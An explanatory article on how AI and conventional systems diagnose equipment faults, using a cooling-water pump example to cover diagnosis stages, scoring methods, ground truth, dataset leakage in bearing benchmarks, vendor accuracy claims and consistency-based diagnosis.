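# AI Diagnosis of Equipment Faults: Reliability, Calibration and Human Reliance

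## What fault diagnosis is and what the machines do

Fault diagnosis means finding out why equipment is malfunctioning from symptoms such as an alarm, a drifting reading or a noise. Engineers began to automate it decades ago with hand-written rules and mathematical models of machines. Statistical classifiers followed, and in the last few years companies have started to sell systems that let factory technicians use a language model, the technology behind chatbots. All of these systems produce a claim about which fault caused the symptoms, and someone then has to decide whether to act on it.

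Much of the field's vocabulary comes from a list that Isermann and Ballé published in 1997, which the International Federation of Automatic Control (IFAC) reproduces online as *Terminology in the Area of Fault Management*. It defines a fault as an unpermitted deviation of some property of a system from its usual condition, and a failure as a permanent loss of the ability to do the required job. A pump with a pitted bearing has a fault, and it has failed once it seizes. Diagnosis is most useful between the two, while the pump still runs.

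In a hypothetical case, a pump that circulates cooling water through a plant triggers a vibration alarm because the sensor on its bearing housing reads 7 millimetres per second, where 2 is normal. The vibration has four possible causes.

- The outer race of the bearing, the fixed ring in which the balls run, has a defect.
- The pump is cavitating: pressure at the inlet has dropped so far that vapour bubbles form in the water and collapse against the impeller.
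- The shafts of the pump and its motor are out of line.
- The vibration sensor is faulty and the pump is healthy.

### The stages of diagnosis

People use "diagnosis" for several tasks, some much harder than others. If the bearing were at fault, a full account of the pump's problem might read as follows.

| Stage | What it settles | The pump |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Whether something is wrong | The vibration is abnormal |
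| Isolation | Which component is at fault | The bearing at the motor end |
| Identification | Which mechanism, and how severe | A pit in the outer race, still small |
| Root cause | Why the fault arose | Water got into the grease |
| Remaining life | How long until failure | About six weeks |

Sources differ on what isolation covers. IFAC includes determining the kind of fault in isolation and leaves only the fault's size and development over time to identification, while *Fault Detection and Isolation Tools (FDITOOLS) User's Guide* (2017), the manual of a software toolbox for designing fault detectors, treats isolation as locating the fault. The narrower usage suits maintenance, because a crew may know which housing to open without knowing what is wrong inside.

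Detection requires a single yes-or-no decision, while isolation requires one for every component, which is why the FDITOOLS guide calls isolation significantly more difficult. With four candidate causes, each present or absent, the pump has sixteen possible states. Detection only has to distinguish the healthy state from the other fifteen, but isolation has to identify which state the pump is in.

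Sometimes the data can show that a fault exists but not which one. *A maturity framework for data driven maintenance* (2024) illustrates this using a fault signature matrix, a table that lists which symptoms each fault produces. Two of the four faults in its example produce exactly the same two symptoms, so an algorithm can detect either fault but cannot tell them apart from those symptoms. Pill and de Kleer, in *Assessing Diagnosis Algorithms*, call such a set of faults an ambiguity group. They describe a chain of digital buffers, components that should pass a signal along unchanged. If a low signal goes in and a high one comes out, one of the buffers must be faulty, but measurements at the two ends cannot show which. The four candidate causes of the pump alarm also begin as an ambiguity group, since each can push a single overall vibration reading up to 7. Narrowing the group would take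 a second kind of observation, because no algorithm can separate the causes from that reading alone.

A diagnosis can also be correct but miss the root cause. *Finding faults* (2021), a study of diagnosis in computer-controlled industrial systems, notes that the visible symptoms often include secondary problems caused by the primary fault. Misaligned shafts overload bearings, for example, so two of the pump's candidate causes can both be true, with one producing the other. If a technician replaces only the bearing, the repair will not last because the shafts are still misaligned.

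Language models can do well at some of these stages and poorly at others. *FactoryBench* (2026) tested six models on recordings from robot arms, many with planted faults. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best at reading the machine's state and at predicting how an event would change the signals, but came fourth at recommending what to do about a problem, which included naming a root cause and setting out a repair. GPT-5.1 led that part with only 21.5 per cent. Weak reasoning may not explain the whole drop, because the task also tests whether a model knows the manufacturer's manual. Both models now have newer successors. The researchers also examined the internal activations of one openly available model. They could detect whether a fault was present with a score of 0.83, well above chance, but could identify the type of fault no better than from an untrained network.

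Performance can differ just as sharply between fault classification and prediction of remaining life. *PHMForge* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gave language models diagnostic software tools and scored them on maintenance tasks. In one set-up, GPT-OSS-120B solved all five fault-classification tasks and none of the five remaining-life tasks. Five tasks are a tiny sample, and some failures were clerical. Another model, for example, truncated lists of a hundred readings before passing them to a tool. On electric motors, the strongest system's most common error was misjudging the severity of a fault. A vendor's claim of accurate "diagnosis" therefore means little unless the vendor says which stage it measured.

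### What goes in and what comes out

**Rules and fault trees.** Engineers write down what they know as rules that take symptoms, either answers to questions or readings compared with thresholds, and return a fault or the next check. A fault tree puts the unwanted event, such as "vibration high", at the top and the events that could produce it on branches below. The technician works down the tree until one branch is left. Anyone can retrace the path to a conclusion, but engineers have to keep the tree up to date because it can't return a fault that nobody entered. In *Adaptive Fehlersuche in der Instandhaltung* ("adaptive troubleshooting in maintenance"), Dixit and Schwab (2026) use a language model to clean up and sort free-text maintenance notes, which then feed curated fault trees. Their system leads the technician through the tree in a dialogue, and they validated it in a two-month test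 at a plant.

**Models of healthy behaviour.** These need no catalogue of faults to begin with. The machine's commands and operating conditions go in, and the model computes the response that a healthy machine would give. The output is the residual, the measured value minus the predicted one:

r = y − ŷ

If the pump's speed, flow and inlet pressure imply a vibration of 2 and the sensor shows 7, the residual, or difference, is 5. One residual can reveal a fault but not identify it. To isolate the fault, engineers compute several residuals that respond to different faults and compare the pattern with a signature matrix, which lists the residuals each fault affects. A broken sensor corrupts the measurement, so the residual can be just as large when the pump is fine.

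**Bayesian networks.** A Bayesian network is a graph that links causes to symptoms and attaches a probability to each link. It uses the observed symptoms to calculate a probability for each cause. The calculation relies on Bayes' rule, which states that the probability of a cause given the evidence is proportional to how common the cause is, multiplied by how likely that evidence would be if the cause were present. Suppose that past alarms on such pumps came from the bearing in 40 per cent of cases, cavitation in 30, misalignment in 20 and the sensor in 10, with only one cause at a time. The operator now reports that inlet pressure fell just before the alarm. Suppose this happens in 80 per cent of cavitation cases and in 10 per cent of cases with each of the other causes. The products are 0.04 for the bearing, 0.24 for cavitation, 0.02 for misalignment and 0.01 for the sensor. Dividing each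 by their sum, 0.31, gives a probability of 77 per cent for cavitation and 13 per cent for the bearing.

Building the network is the hard part, because someone has to collect all those links from manuals and experienced staff. The Japanese engineering group Hitachi has tried to automate this step and planned to present part of the work at a conference in March 2026. Hitachi says generative AI extracts the relations among causes, symptoms and confirmation procedures from the troubleshooting flowcharts and tables in an equipment manual, then builds a Bayesian network from them. Maintenance staff enter the symptoms they see and get a list of probable causes, with the most likely first. After they confirm the cause and make the repair, the result is used to update the network's probabilities, so the ranking can adapt as the machine ages and its typical faults change. This feedback probably matters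 a good deal, because a troubleshooting flowchart gives an order of checks but seldom shows how often each cause occurs.

Hitachi reports that turning a manual into a finished network took about a tenth of the usual labour. It has not published how often the top-ranked cause is the true one.

Pill and de Kleer use a small calculation to show how a good ranking of suspect components reduces the number of replacements. Three components have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 of being the faulty one, and a technician replaces them in that order until the symptoms stop. The first replacement is certain, the second happens with probability 0.4 and the third with probability 0.1, which makes 1.5 replacements on average. The reverse order would take 2.5. Both averages assume that the probabilities are correct. Bayesian networks can also be quick. In *The ProADAPT System in the 2009 Diagnostic Challenge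 Competition*, Ricks and Mengshoel report over 96 per cent accuracy on two electrical power systems modelled on a NASA testbed, with a mean diagnosis time under one second.

A trained classifier learns from labelled recordings to give a stretch of signal one label from a fixed list, usually with a score. On familiar data the results can look almost perfect. *A Multi-level Information Integration Framework for Physically Verifiable Fault Diagnosis* (2026) reports 99.81 per cent accuracy on a standard set of bearing recordings with ten classes, and a representative run got 5 of 2,367 test samples wrong. But a classifier can only name faults on its list. The dataset behind *A Trustworthy Industrial Fault Diagnosis Architecture* (2025) is close to the pump case, with 2,100 vibration samples from rotating machinery that cover bearing damage, misalignment, cavitation, three other faults and the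 healthy state. A classifier with only those seven labels could not identify a faulty sensor, the pump's fourth candidate cause, however much data it had on the others.

**Language models** accept almost anything in text form, including the technician's question, manuals, repair logs, descriptions of drawings and the output of other software. They return prose that names a suspected part, usually with reasons and suggested checks. *Foundation-Model-Based Agents in Industrial Automation* (2026), a survey, credits them with handling mixed symptoms and unstructured maintenance logs, and lists invented content, unstable output and delay as serious limits for diagnosis. Hitachi sells one, separate from its Bayesian system. According to the launch press release, *工場の設備故障診断を支援する AI エージェント* (2026), a maintenance worker who finds a fault asks about it on a tablet and gets a cause and a countermeasure.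 The equipment covered includes pumps and valves. The science writer Moriyama, in a sponsored article on Hitachi's website, gives a response time of about 10 seconds and an accuracy above 90 per cent, against 67 per cent for a general-purpose model. These accuracy figures have little evidence behind them if they come from the evaluation that Hitachi (2025) described at the start of the trial, in which two experienced technicians rated the answers for five failure situations on five types of equipment.

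In practice, some systems combine these categories. Hitachi's generative AI builds a network that then does the calculations, and *When LLMs Sit Above Diagnostic Tools* (2026) lists several systems in which a language model interprets or coordinates the output of conventional diagnostic tools.

### Who acts on the answer, and how fast

Traditionally, an expert responds to a fault by inferring possible causes from experience and then inspecting the equipment to see which one is right. Fujiu (2025) points out that factories no longer have enough of these experts, so non-experts often do the first troubleshooting. Vendors aim their products at this shortage. The shortage also means that the person who receives the machine's answer often lacks the expertise to notice when it is wrong.

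The time available for diagnosis varies widely, and the figures here are rough orders of magnitude. A pilot with an engine warning during take-off has seconds. A control-room operator may have minutes before a protective system shuts the plant down. An on-call engineer with a failing cloud service, which is software but presents a similar problem, has minutes to an hour or so. A technician beside a stopped production line has hours, and each hour of downtime is expensive. A workshop with a pump on the bench can take days. Astronauts can be at either end of this range, depending on whether the fault is a cabin leak or a slowly degrading filter.

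A diagnosis that takes ten seconds is fast for a workshop technician but too slow to help a pilot. Computing time is only part of the delay, because some faults, as Pill and de Kleer observe, take a while to show up in the measured signals. One diagnosis may also have to serve people who need it at different speeds. TuLAUT's *LiU-ICE Industrial Fault Diagnosis Benchmark*, a public test set for diagnosis software, assumes a system that helps the controller choose countermeasures during operation and helps workshop technicians cut downtime. It warns that wrongly ruling out the true fault raises costs and reduces trust in the system.

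The pump's operator has a few minutes to decide whether to switch to the standby unit, and may only need to know that the vibration is real. The technician who comes in the afternoon needs to know which component is faulty and the mechanism of the fault before ordering parts. The person planning next month's maintenance wants to know the remaining life. Suppose the screen shows "outer-race bearing defect, 85 per cent". Is the diagnosis right? If it is wrong, does anything in the system's output, including the 85 per cent, indicate that? What should the operator do in the minutes available?

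## When a diagnosis counts as correct

Suppose a technician opens the pump the next morning and finds a small pit in the outer race of the motor-end bearing. Most people would call the diagnosis correct because the screen showed "outer-race bearing defect", though it could still have been too vague for the repair or right only by luck. If the technician had not opened the pump, nobody would know whether the diagnosis was correct.

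### How specific the answer has to be

The diagnoses "bearing", "outer-race defect" and "lubricant contaminated at the last service" can all be true of the same pump, but they call for different work. The first is enough to fetch a spare. The second helps a planner estimate how long the pump can keep running. The third is a reason to check the grease supply and every other pump greased from the same drum.

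Before scoring a diagnosis, a tester has to decide how specific a correct answer must be. At an air-conditioner factory in Japan, a cylinder that weighs out refrigerant took in 530 grams instead of 500. *Industrial AI Agents Beyond RAG* (Yoshimura and Nonaka, 2026) compares two answers from Hitachi's diagnostic assistant. The version that had only past work records attributed the fault to a valve in the cylinder and listed "valves" as the parts to check. The version that also had the plant's drawings listed two solenoid valves, SV-5A and SV-5B, and an automatic valve, ATV-303. If ATV-303 was leaking, both answers were true. A grader who accepted "valve" would have given them equal marks, even though only the second identified which valves to check.

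### Fault rates, ranked lists and repair costs

Pill and de Kleer begin with the simplest scoring rule, which gives an algorithm one point if it names the actual fault and none if it doesn't, then averages the points over the test cases. This rule gives misleading scores when some faults are more common than others. In their example, four components account for 0.1, 1, 10 and 88.9 per cent of all faults. An algorithm that recognises faults in the three rarer components, but never in the common one, scores 75 per cent on a test with equal numbers of each. In service it would be right about 11 per cent of the time. An algorithm that recognises only the common fault scores 25 per cent on the same test but would be right in 89 per cent of real cases. Weighting each fault by how often it occurs corrects the problem, but requires knowing the fault rates.

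Scoring is also difficult when faults form an ambiguity group, meaning that the data cannot separate them. An algorithm that names the wrong fault in the group has done no worse than an algorithm that happened to name the right one. Pill and de Kleer suggest giving credit for the share of the group that the algorithm returns, so naming one of two indistinguishable faults earns half a point. Under that rule, a system does not raise its score by giving a more specific diagnosis than the measurements support.

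Many systems return a ranked list, and their developers report how often the true fault comes first (top-1 accuracy) or among the first three (top-3 accuracy). Top-3 accuracy is usually higher, but it is less informative when there are few candidates. With the pump's four candidate causes, three random guesses would include the true one 75 per cent of the time. In a plant with two hundred components, they would include the faulty one only 1.5 per cent of the time, so a top-3 accuracy of 75 per cent would be impressive.

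A list also leaves the technician with work to do, and Pill and de Kleer argue that the cost of this work is the better measure. Their three-component example counted every replacement as equal. When repairs differ in cost, the expected total for trying the candidates in order is

C = c₁ + c₂(1 − p₁) + c₃(1 − p₁ − p₂) + …

where c is the cost of each repair and p the probability that it is the right one. Say the pump's candidates have come down to the bearing, with a probability of 0.8 and a five-hour repair, and the vibration sensor, with a probability of 0.2 and a half-hour swap. Starting with the bearing takes 5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 5.1 hours on average. Starting with the sensor takes 0.5 + 0.8 × 5 = 4.5 hours. The technician should try the less likely cause first, and a top-1 score would give the system no credit for having listed it.

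Past diagnosis competitions used a score of this kind, which deducts points for missed faults and for healthy parts that the technician would replace needlessly. In a system of ten components with one fault, an algorithm that names the wrong component still gets 0.4 out of 1. It loses 0.5 for the missed fault, because the technician must now search the nine parts it had marked healthy, and only 0.1 for the needless replacement. After finalising the rules, the organisers noticed that the score did not account for ambiguity groups. To do well, competitors had to list as many members of a group as they could, and results were much lower than expected.

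### More than one fault

A pump can have misaligned shafts and a pitted bearing at the same time, and a classifier that returns a single label can't report both. *Towards a more realistic evaluation of machine learning models* (Vieira, Bauler and colleagues, 2025) recommends asking a separate yes-or-no question about each type of fault. A tester can then give credit for the bearing while recording a miss on the shafts, and can count missed faults separately from false alarms, which are usually less serious. An operator who sees only "no" answers still can't conclude that the machine is healthy, because it may have a fault that isn't on the list.

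Data on combined faults are scarce. Vieira and colleagues left out the three bearings in one of their collections that had damage to both races, because three were too few to learn from. The number of possible combinations also grows very fast with the number of components. Pill and de Kleer note that when resistors are connected in series, faults in any one or more of them could explain a wrong reading at the ends, so ten resistors give 1,023 possible diagnoses.

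Two faults can hide each other. An inverter turns a high signal into a low one and a low signal into a high one. If two inverters in a row both fail by passing signals through unchanged, the output is the same as if both worked. Even a good algorithm will report that the circuit works if it has only the input and output to go on.

### Right for the wrong reason

A grounded diagnosis is one that the system reached through evidence that supports it. Being grounded and being correct are separate properties.

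A system that answers "bearing" to every vibration alarm will be right 40 per cent of the time under the alarm history assumed earlier, because bearings caused that share of the alarms. It was right about this pump, but its diagnosis was ungrounded because it ignored the vibration signal.

Now suppose the bearing is sound but the sensor is broken, and electrical interference adds regular pulses to its signal at the same rate at which balls would roll over a pit in the outer race. A system that reports an outer-race defect from these pulses has reasoned as a good vibration analyst would, but its diagnosis is wrong because the readings don't reflect the pump's condition. Better reasoning about the same signal won't help, but independent evidence, such as a reading from a second sensor, might.

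For a single pump, a plant manager can fairly care only about the repair, but over a hundred pumps it also matters how the system reaches its answers. The lucky system's hit rate depends entirely on how common bearing faults are, so it will drop at a site where cavitation is the usual problem, and nobody will be able to tell from the answers themselves. A responder also needs to know what an answer is based on in order to check it. Similarly, Pill and de Kleer define a diagnosis as "clairvoyant" if it names a fault before the observations could have supported it, and they class it as unsound even if the fault later appears. Some recent benchmarks for language models also score both the answer and the evidence for it.

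### Where the true answer comes from

All of these scores presuppose that somebody knows the actual fault. Engineers have four main ways of establishing it, and each can go wrong.

The cleanest way to know the correct diagnosis is to plant the fault, for example by cutting a notch into a bearing. But artificial damage may not behave like wear. Researchers at Paderborn University damaged some bearings artificially and wore others out in accelerated life tests, and Vieira and colleagues cite their finding that models trained on artificial damage did poorly on the worn bearings. A planted fault may also leave no trace. If a logic inverter's output is stuck low and its input is high, the output is still correct. Testers who accept only the planted fault as correct will then mark an algorithm wrong for missing a fault it could not detect. Pill and de Kleer instead propose working out which diagnoses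 are consistent with the observations and scoring against those, though this takes a lot of computation for large systems.

Simulation lets engineers introduce hundreds of faults without damaging equipment, and according to Pill and de Kleer it is the usual way to evaluate diagnostic algorithms. A simulation includes only the faults the modeller thought of and the sensor noise the modeller chose. If the diagnostic system uses the same equations as the simulator, the test will overstate the system's accuracy.

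Taking the machine apart comes closer to seeing the fault directly. An opened bearing shows damage, though not always its cause. Quite often the inspection finds nothing. Aircraft maintenance calls this "no fault found", which Aviation Today's *Special Report Avoiding NFF* (2005) defines as a component seeming to fail in flight when the workshop cannot find a failure. Hardeman reported from an airline meeting in September 1995 that British Airways put its rate at 38 per cent of the avionics units it removed for apparent defects, at a cost of £34 million a year. Thai Airways gave a rate above 50 per cent. Those figures are three decades old and concern electronics, so they are weak evidence about pumps today. Cranfield University's *What are the safety implications of no fault found?* classes 23.7 per cent of one set of maintenance work orders as no fault found. That figure is a prediction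 from three methods combined, one of which used AI, and nobody had confirmed each case on a test bench.

Khan, Phillips and colleagues treat a "no fault found" tag as evidence that someone removed a serviceable part and that troubleshooting failed to find the root cause, which would make the diagnosis wrong. But Aviation Today links the problem to intermittent failures, and a connection that opens only when it is cold and shaking can pass every test on a warm bench. The diagnosis may therefore have been right, and a tester should log the case as unresolved. *Evaluation and Improvement of Unscheduled Removal Component Reliability Calculation Method* (Suciati and Suwondo, 2019) describes a workshop that sorts removed parts into those with no fault, those with the fault that prompted the removal, and those with some other defect. In the last case, the diagnosis was right that the part was faulty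 but wrong about the fault.

Finally, the technician can make the repair and see whether the symptom goes away. Pill and de Kleer accept this as a check that a diagnosis was sound, and it is often the only check a factory makes. But the symptom can go away even if the diagnosis was wrong. To replace the pump's bearing, a technician may have to uncouple the motor and realign the shafts. If the vibration then falls back to 2 millimetres per second, the technician will blame the bearing even if misalignment was the real cause. An intermittent fault may also stop for a while on its own. A symptom can also persist after a correct diagnosis. A technician who rightly replaces a blown fuse will see the new one blow too if the short circuit that blew the first is still there.

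### The standard test sets

Four public collections recur in this field. Vieira and colleagues describe the first two below in detail, and *When LLMs Sit Above Diagnostic Tools* uses all four.

| Collection | Where the faults come from | Size | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case Western Reserve University bearings | Pits that an electric spark eroded into the metal, 7 to 28 thousandths of an inch wide | Four motor loads, recordings of about 10 seconds | One pair of healthy bearings |
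| Paderborn University bearings | Artificial damage and accelerated life tests | 6 healthy bearings, 12 with artificial damage, 14 with worn-in damage | Few bearings for each kind of fault |
| XJTU-SY bearings | Accelerated life tests that run to failure | 88 recordings from 11 bearings in *When LLMs Sit Above Diagnostic Tools* | The end state is known, the moment the fault began is not |
| Tennessee Eastman | A simulated chemical plant | 150 simulated runs in the main test of *When LLMs Sit Above Diagnostic Tools* | No physical equipment |

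Classifiers get close to perfect scores on the bearing sets, largely because of how researchers divide the recordings. A ten-second recording makes ten one-second pieces. If a researcher shuffles all the pieces and sets some aside for the test, the classifier is tested on pieces from the same recordings, and the same bearings, as those it trained on. It can then score well by recognising the bearing rather than the fault. This is a form of data leakage, in which a model does better in a test by using information it would not have in real use. Medical research has had similar cases, such as models that "predicted" high blood pressure from the patient's use of drugs for it.

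If a researcher trains on recordings at one load and tests on recordings at another, the same physical bearings still appear in both sets, and each may have its own signature that persists when the load changes. Vieira and colleagues argue for splitting by bearing instead, so that all recordings of a given bearing go either into training or into the test. This matches factory use, where the next bearing to fail will be one that was not in the system's training data.

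They show the effect with an artificial example of 48 bearings, half of them faulty. Each sample carries three weak signals that depend on the fault and a strong signal unique to its bearing. The best possible accuracy from the fault signals alone is 90.3 per cent. When the test included bearings from the training data, both of the classifiers they tried exceeded that limit, which was possible only because they also used the signals unique to each bearing. The leak also made logistic regression, which can memorise many bearings at once, look better than a small decision tree, although the tree did better on new bearings once it had trained on four or more.

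In earlier studies using real recordings, accuracy fell from near 100 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent when researchers switched to stricter splits between training and test data. Part of that drop could be because holding bearings back for the test leaves fewer for training. Vieira and colleagues therefore kept the trained model fixed and changed only the test data, and they attribute the remaining gap to leakage. They also found that training on more bearings helped on every collection where they varied the number.

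They report their own results on unseen bearings as the chance that a sample with a given fault gets a higher score than a sample without it, where 50 per cent is guessing. The best model reached about 93 per cent on a collection from the University of Ottawa, 85 on the Case Western bearings and 80 on Paderborn's naturally damaged ones. An average like that can hide a weakness. When they set the Paderborn model to catch 90 per cent of outer-race defects, it raised a false alarm on 60 per cent of the samples without such a defect.

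*Benchmarking deep learning models for bearing fault diagnosis using the CWRU dataset* (2024) reports that all the fully healthy recordings in the Case Western set come from a single configuration, so dividing them between training and test sets always causes leakage. Vieira and colleagues avoided this by dropping those recordings. For healthy examples, they instead used the healthy bearing at the opposite end of the shaft from each fault, with one end for training and the other for testing.

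Leaky tests are still the norm. Of 18 papers from 2025 that Vieira and colleagues examined, eight split the data at random, nine split it by operating condition, and one gave no method. They reported accuracies from above 94 per cent to 100 per cent. The creators of the Paderborn set reported 98.3 per cent even with what looks like a strict split by bearing, but Vieira and colleagues could not reproduce that result. *When LLMs Sit Above Diagnostic Tools* is more careful and leaves out whole bearings on the Paderborn and XJTU-SY sets, but on the Case Western set it leaves out only one recording file at a time. Each faulty bearing in that set was run at four loads, so other recordings of the same bearing can stay in the training data.

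### Diagnoses that nobody checks

Field records avoid artificial damage and shuffled recordings, but they are incomplete. Suppose a plant logs 200 diagnoses in a year. Technicians inspect 120 of the machines and confirm the diagnosis on 90. The vendor reports an accuracy of 75 per cent (90 out of 120), which leaves out the 80 diagnoses that nobody checked.

Nobody knows whether the other 80 diagnoses were correct. The system's accuracy was 45 per cent (90 of 200) if all of them were wrong and 85 per cent (170 of 200) if all were right, and the true rate could be anywhere in that range. More inspections of the same kind won't necessarily narrow it, because technicians don't pick machines at random. They may open the ones where the diagnosis looks doubtful, which makes the system seem less accurate than it is, or skip the awkward cases, which makes it seem more accurate.

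The range also holds only if every inspection gives a clear answer. If ten of the 30 unconfirmed diagnoses ended in "no fault found" and count as unresolved, the upper limit rises to 90 per cent.

Opening a small random sample of the unchecked machines would help a good deal, because the estimate would no longer depend on guessing why technicians left some machines closed. If the plant opened 20 of the 80 at random and confirmed ten diagnoses, the best estimate would be that half of the 80 were right. That would bring the total to 130 out of 200, or 65 per cent. Because the sample is so small, the true figure would probably lie between about 56 and 74 per cent, which is still a wide range.

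A clean record can mislead in the same way. If 30 checks turn up no error, the system may still be wrong fairly often. The largest error rate e that fits with this at 95 per cent confidence solves

(1 − e)³⁰ = 0.05

and comes to 9.5 per cent, or roughly one diagnosis in ten. Getting the limit down to 1 per cent takes about 300 checks without a single error. Both figures assume that the checks are a random sample of the system's work, and a vendor's demonstration cases seldom are.

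### Hitachi's figures from Daikin

The rise from 67 per cent to over 90 that Hitachi reports for its assistant comes from work with the air-conditioner maker Daikin, and both figures are Hitachi's own. The two companies began a trial at a Daikin factory in Sakai in April 2025, but Hitachi (2025) attributes the 90 per cent to a preliminary test before the trial. Moriyama (2026) attributes the improvement to the joint work with Daikin and does not mention the earlier test. Yoshimura and Nonaka, who work at Hitachi, write that the pilot validated the result but give no separate figure for the pilot.

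Hitachi's *ダイキンと日立が協創、工場の設備故障診断を支援する AI エージェントの実用化に向けた試験運用を開始* (2025), the Japanese version of the announcement, makes clear that the preliminary test used five failure situations for each type of equipment, or only 25 cases in all. If the assistant had been right on 23 of them, the 95 per cent confidence interval for its true accuracy would be about 74 to 99 per cent, assuming the cases were typical of the factory's faults.

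It is also unclear how the percentages were calculated, because no whole number of cases out of 25 gives 67 per cent. They may be average marks, since the two technicians who judged the answers used a five-point scale, or the experts may have accepted several causes per case. Yoshimura and Nonaka define their measure, "recall", as the rate at which the expert's answer appears in the AI's output, which is closer to top-3 accuracy than to top-1. In the refrigerant example, the output named three valves and would have counted as a success if the expert had picked any of them. A longer list can raise this score but cannot lower it, even though it gives the technician more valves to inspect.

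Yoshimura and Nonaka count a diagnosis as correct if an expert judges it correct. They don't report which of the three valves was actually faulty, or whether the experts wrote down their own answers before seeing the assistant's. They say the assistant matches or beats an average maintenance engineer, and quote technicians who agree, but don't report how engineers scored on the same cases.

The 67 per cent baseline came from GPT-4o, a 2024 model, with access to past work records. The improved version used the same model but added the plant's drawings and a method of accident analysis called STAMP, which examines how the parts of a system control one another. The gain could come from either addition. Hitachi says that people currently convert the drawings into a form the model can use, so the result also depends on how well they do this.

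Results also depend on the mix of test cases. Yoshimura and Nonaka report that an early version based on records could handle a familiar gas leak, could detect a clog but not locate it, and got an unfamiliar fault wrong. The gap between the two versions would therefore be wider on a test full of unfamiliar faults than on one full of repeats. Their slides also show the same overfilled cylinder twice, and the version without drawings attributes the fault to a sensor in one place and a valve in the other. The two answers may come from different versions of the system, or from the same version on different days. Pill and de Kleer advise running an algorithm several times on each problem if its output can vary, and Hitachi has not said whether it did.

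Hitachi's February 2026 launch announcement repeats the comparison with ordinary technicians but adds no new accuracy figure. The companies had planned to finish the Daikin trial by September 2025. Readers could answer most of these questions with a log that lists, for each case in the trial, the assistant's first-ranked cause and what technicians found when they opened the equipment, along with a count of the cases in which they never opened it.

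## Checking a diagnosis against physical evidence

A technician can check a diagnosis of "outer-race bearing defect" because a physical defect would have effects beyond the reading that set off the alarm. If the outer race of a pump bearing has a pit, the balls strike it as they roll past, at a rate the technician can calculate from the bearing's dimensions and the shaft speed. A second sensor on the same housing should also detect these strikes, and raising the inlet pressure should have little effect. If the pump is cavitating instead, raising the inlet pressure should make it quieter, and the sensors should not detect regular strikes at the calculated rate.

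Any diagnosis that names a cause makes predictions about other measurements, and a false prediction counts against it. Suppose a vibration alarm could be due to any of three mechanical faults or to a faulty sensor, and the alarm reading alone can't show which. All three mechanical faults would produce a reading near 7 millimetres per second at the housing. If a technician holds a portable vibration meter there and it reads 2, the sensor is probably faulty.

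### Conflicts and minimal diagnoses

Two papers in *Artificial Intelligence* turned this reasoning into a procedure now known as consistency-based diagnosis. Reiter (1987), in *A Theory of Diagnosis from First Principles*, set out the logic. de Kleer and Williams (1987), in *Diagnosing Multiple Faults*, described a working program that they tried on digital circuits. Both approaches start from a description of how each component behaves when it works and don't require a list of the ways it can break.

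Both papers use a small arithmetic circuit as an example, and three of its components are enough to show the method. Multiplier M1 receives 3 and 2, multiplier M2 receives 2 and 3, and adder A1 adds their outputs. If all three work, A1 should output 6 + 6 = 12, but the measured output is 10.

The prediction of 12 relied on all three components, so at least one of them must be faulty. The set {M1, M2, A1} is called a conflict, meaning a set of components that can't all be healthy given the observations. Reiter defines a diagnosis as a minimal set of components that, if assumed faulty while the rest are assumed healthy, removes the contradiction. In his notation, SD is the description of the system, OBS the observations and AB(c) the statement that component c is abnormal. A set Δ is a diagnosis if it is minimal and

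SD ∪ OBS ∪ {AB(c) : c in Δ} ∪ {¬AB(c) : c not in Δ}

is consistent. Here {M1}, {M2} and {A1} all qualify. The pair {M1, M2} would also explain the 10, but it isn't minimal because either multiplier is enough by itself.

Reiter proved that the diagnoses are the minimal "hitting sets" of the conflicts. A hitting set contains at least one component from every conflict, so each new conflict can rule out possible diagnoses. The full circuit has a second conflict. M2 also feeds another adder, A2, which adds M2's output to that of a third multiplier, M3, whose inputs are 2 and 3. A2's output is 12, as it should be. But if M1 and A1 are healthy, the first result of 10 means that M2 is putting out 4 instead of 6. If M3 and A2 are also healthy, A2's output should be 4 + 6 = 10. It is 12, so {M1, A1, M3, A2} is also a conflict. A fault in M2 alone would explain the first conflict but not the second,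 so A2's normal reading rules it out and leaves four diagnoses: {M1}, {A1}, {M2, M3} and {M2, A2}.

*How should I compute my candidates?* (2022) still states the hitting-set property in the same form. But Greiner, Smith and Wilkerson showed that Reiter's published procedure for finding the sets can miss some diagnoses, and they published a corrected version with a proof.

To narrow the list further, someone has to take another measurement. The wire from M1 to A1 carries 4 if M1 is the only faulty component and 6 if A1 is. The wire out of M2 carries 6 in both cases, so measuring it would be a waste of time. De Kleer and Williams choose between measurements using entropy, a measure of how uncertain the diagnosis still is:

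H = −Σ p log p

where p is the probability of each candidate. If M1 and A1 are equally likely and double faults are rare enough to ignore, H is 1 bit, using logarithms to base 2. Measuring M1's output brings it down to 0, while measuring M2's output leaves it at 1. Their program picks the measurement with the lowest expected entropy.

Because the method needs only models of healthy behaviour, it can find a component that has failed in a way nobody foresaw. But it assumes a broken component can do anything, so it may keep candidate diagnoses that require behaviour no real failure could produce. A correct output doesn't prove that a component is healthy either, since the fault may not show with the current inputs. De Kleer and Williams also assumed that behaviour doesn't change over time, which excludes intermittent faults. De Kleer later extended the method to cover them in *Diagnosing Multiple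 Persistent and Intermittent Faults*. In *Issues in Model Based Troubleshooting*, Hamscher and Davis (1987) considered the problem largely solved for simple static devices, but difficult for devices that change over time, are complex, or fail in ways the program's hypotheses don't cover.

A pump with fluctuating flow and gradual wear is one of these harder cases. The logic also treats every observation as true, so an engineer applying it to the pump could diagnose a faulty vibration sensor only if they had listed the sensor as a component.

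### Residuals and fault signatures

In a digital circuit, a mismatch between measured and predicted values, such as 10 and 12, is plainly a contradiction. A pump's measurements never match its model exactly, so engineers treat a residual (the gap between measurement and model) as a symptom only if it exceeds a threshold. In the table, 1 means that a fault should push the residual over its threshold, and 0 means that it should not.

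| Fault | Fixed vibration sensor | Portable meter on the same housing | Pressure rise across the pump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outer-race defect | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Cavitation | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Misaligned shafts | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Faulty vibration sensor | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Each row is the signature of a fault. The portable meter distinguishes the faulty sensor from the mechanical causes, and the pressure rise distinguishes cavitation from the rest, because vapour bubbles reduce the pressure the pump can deliver. The outer-race defect and the misalignment both have the signature 1, 1, 0, so they remain an ambiguity group.

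A technician can distinguish misaligned shafts from a pit in a bearing's outer race by analyzing the frequencies of the pump's vibration while it runs. Misaligned shafts mainly shake the pump once or twice per revolution, while a pit in the outer race produces impacts at a rate that is usually not a whole multiple of the shaft speed. Measuring the alignment directly would also work but usually means stopping the pump.

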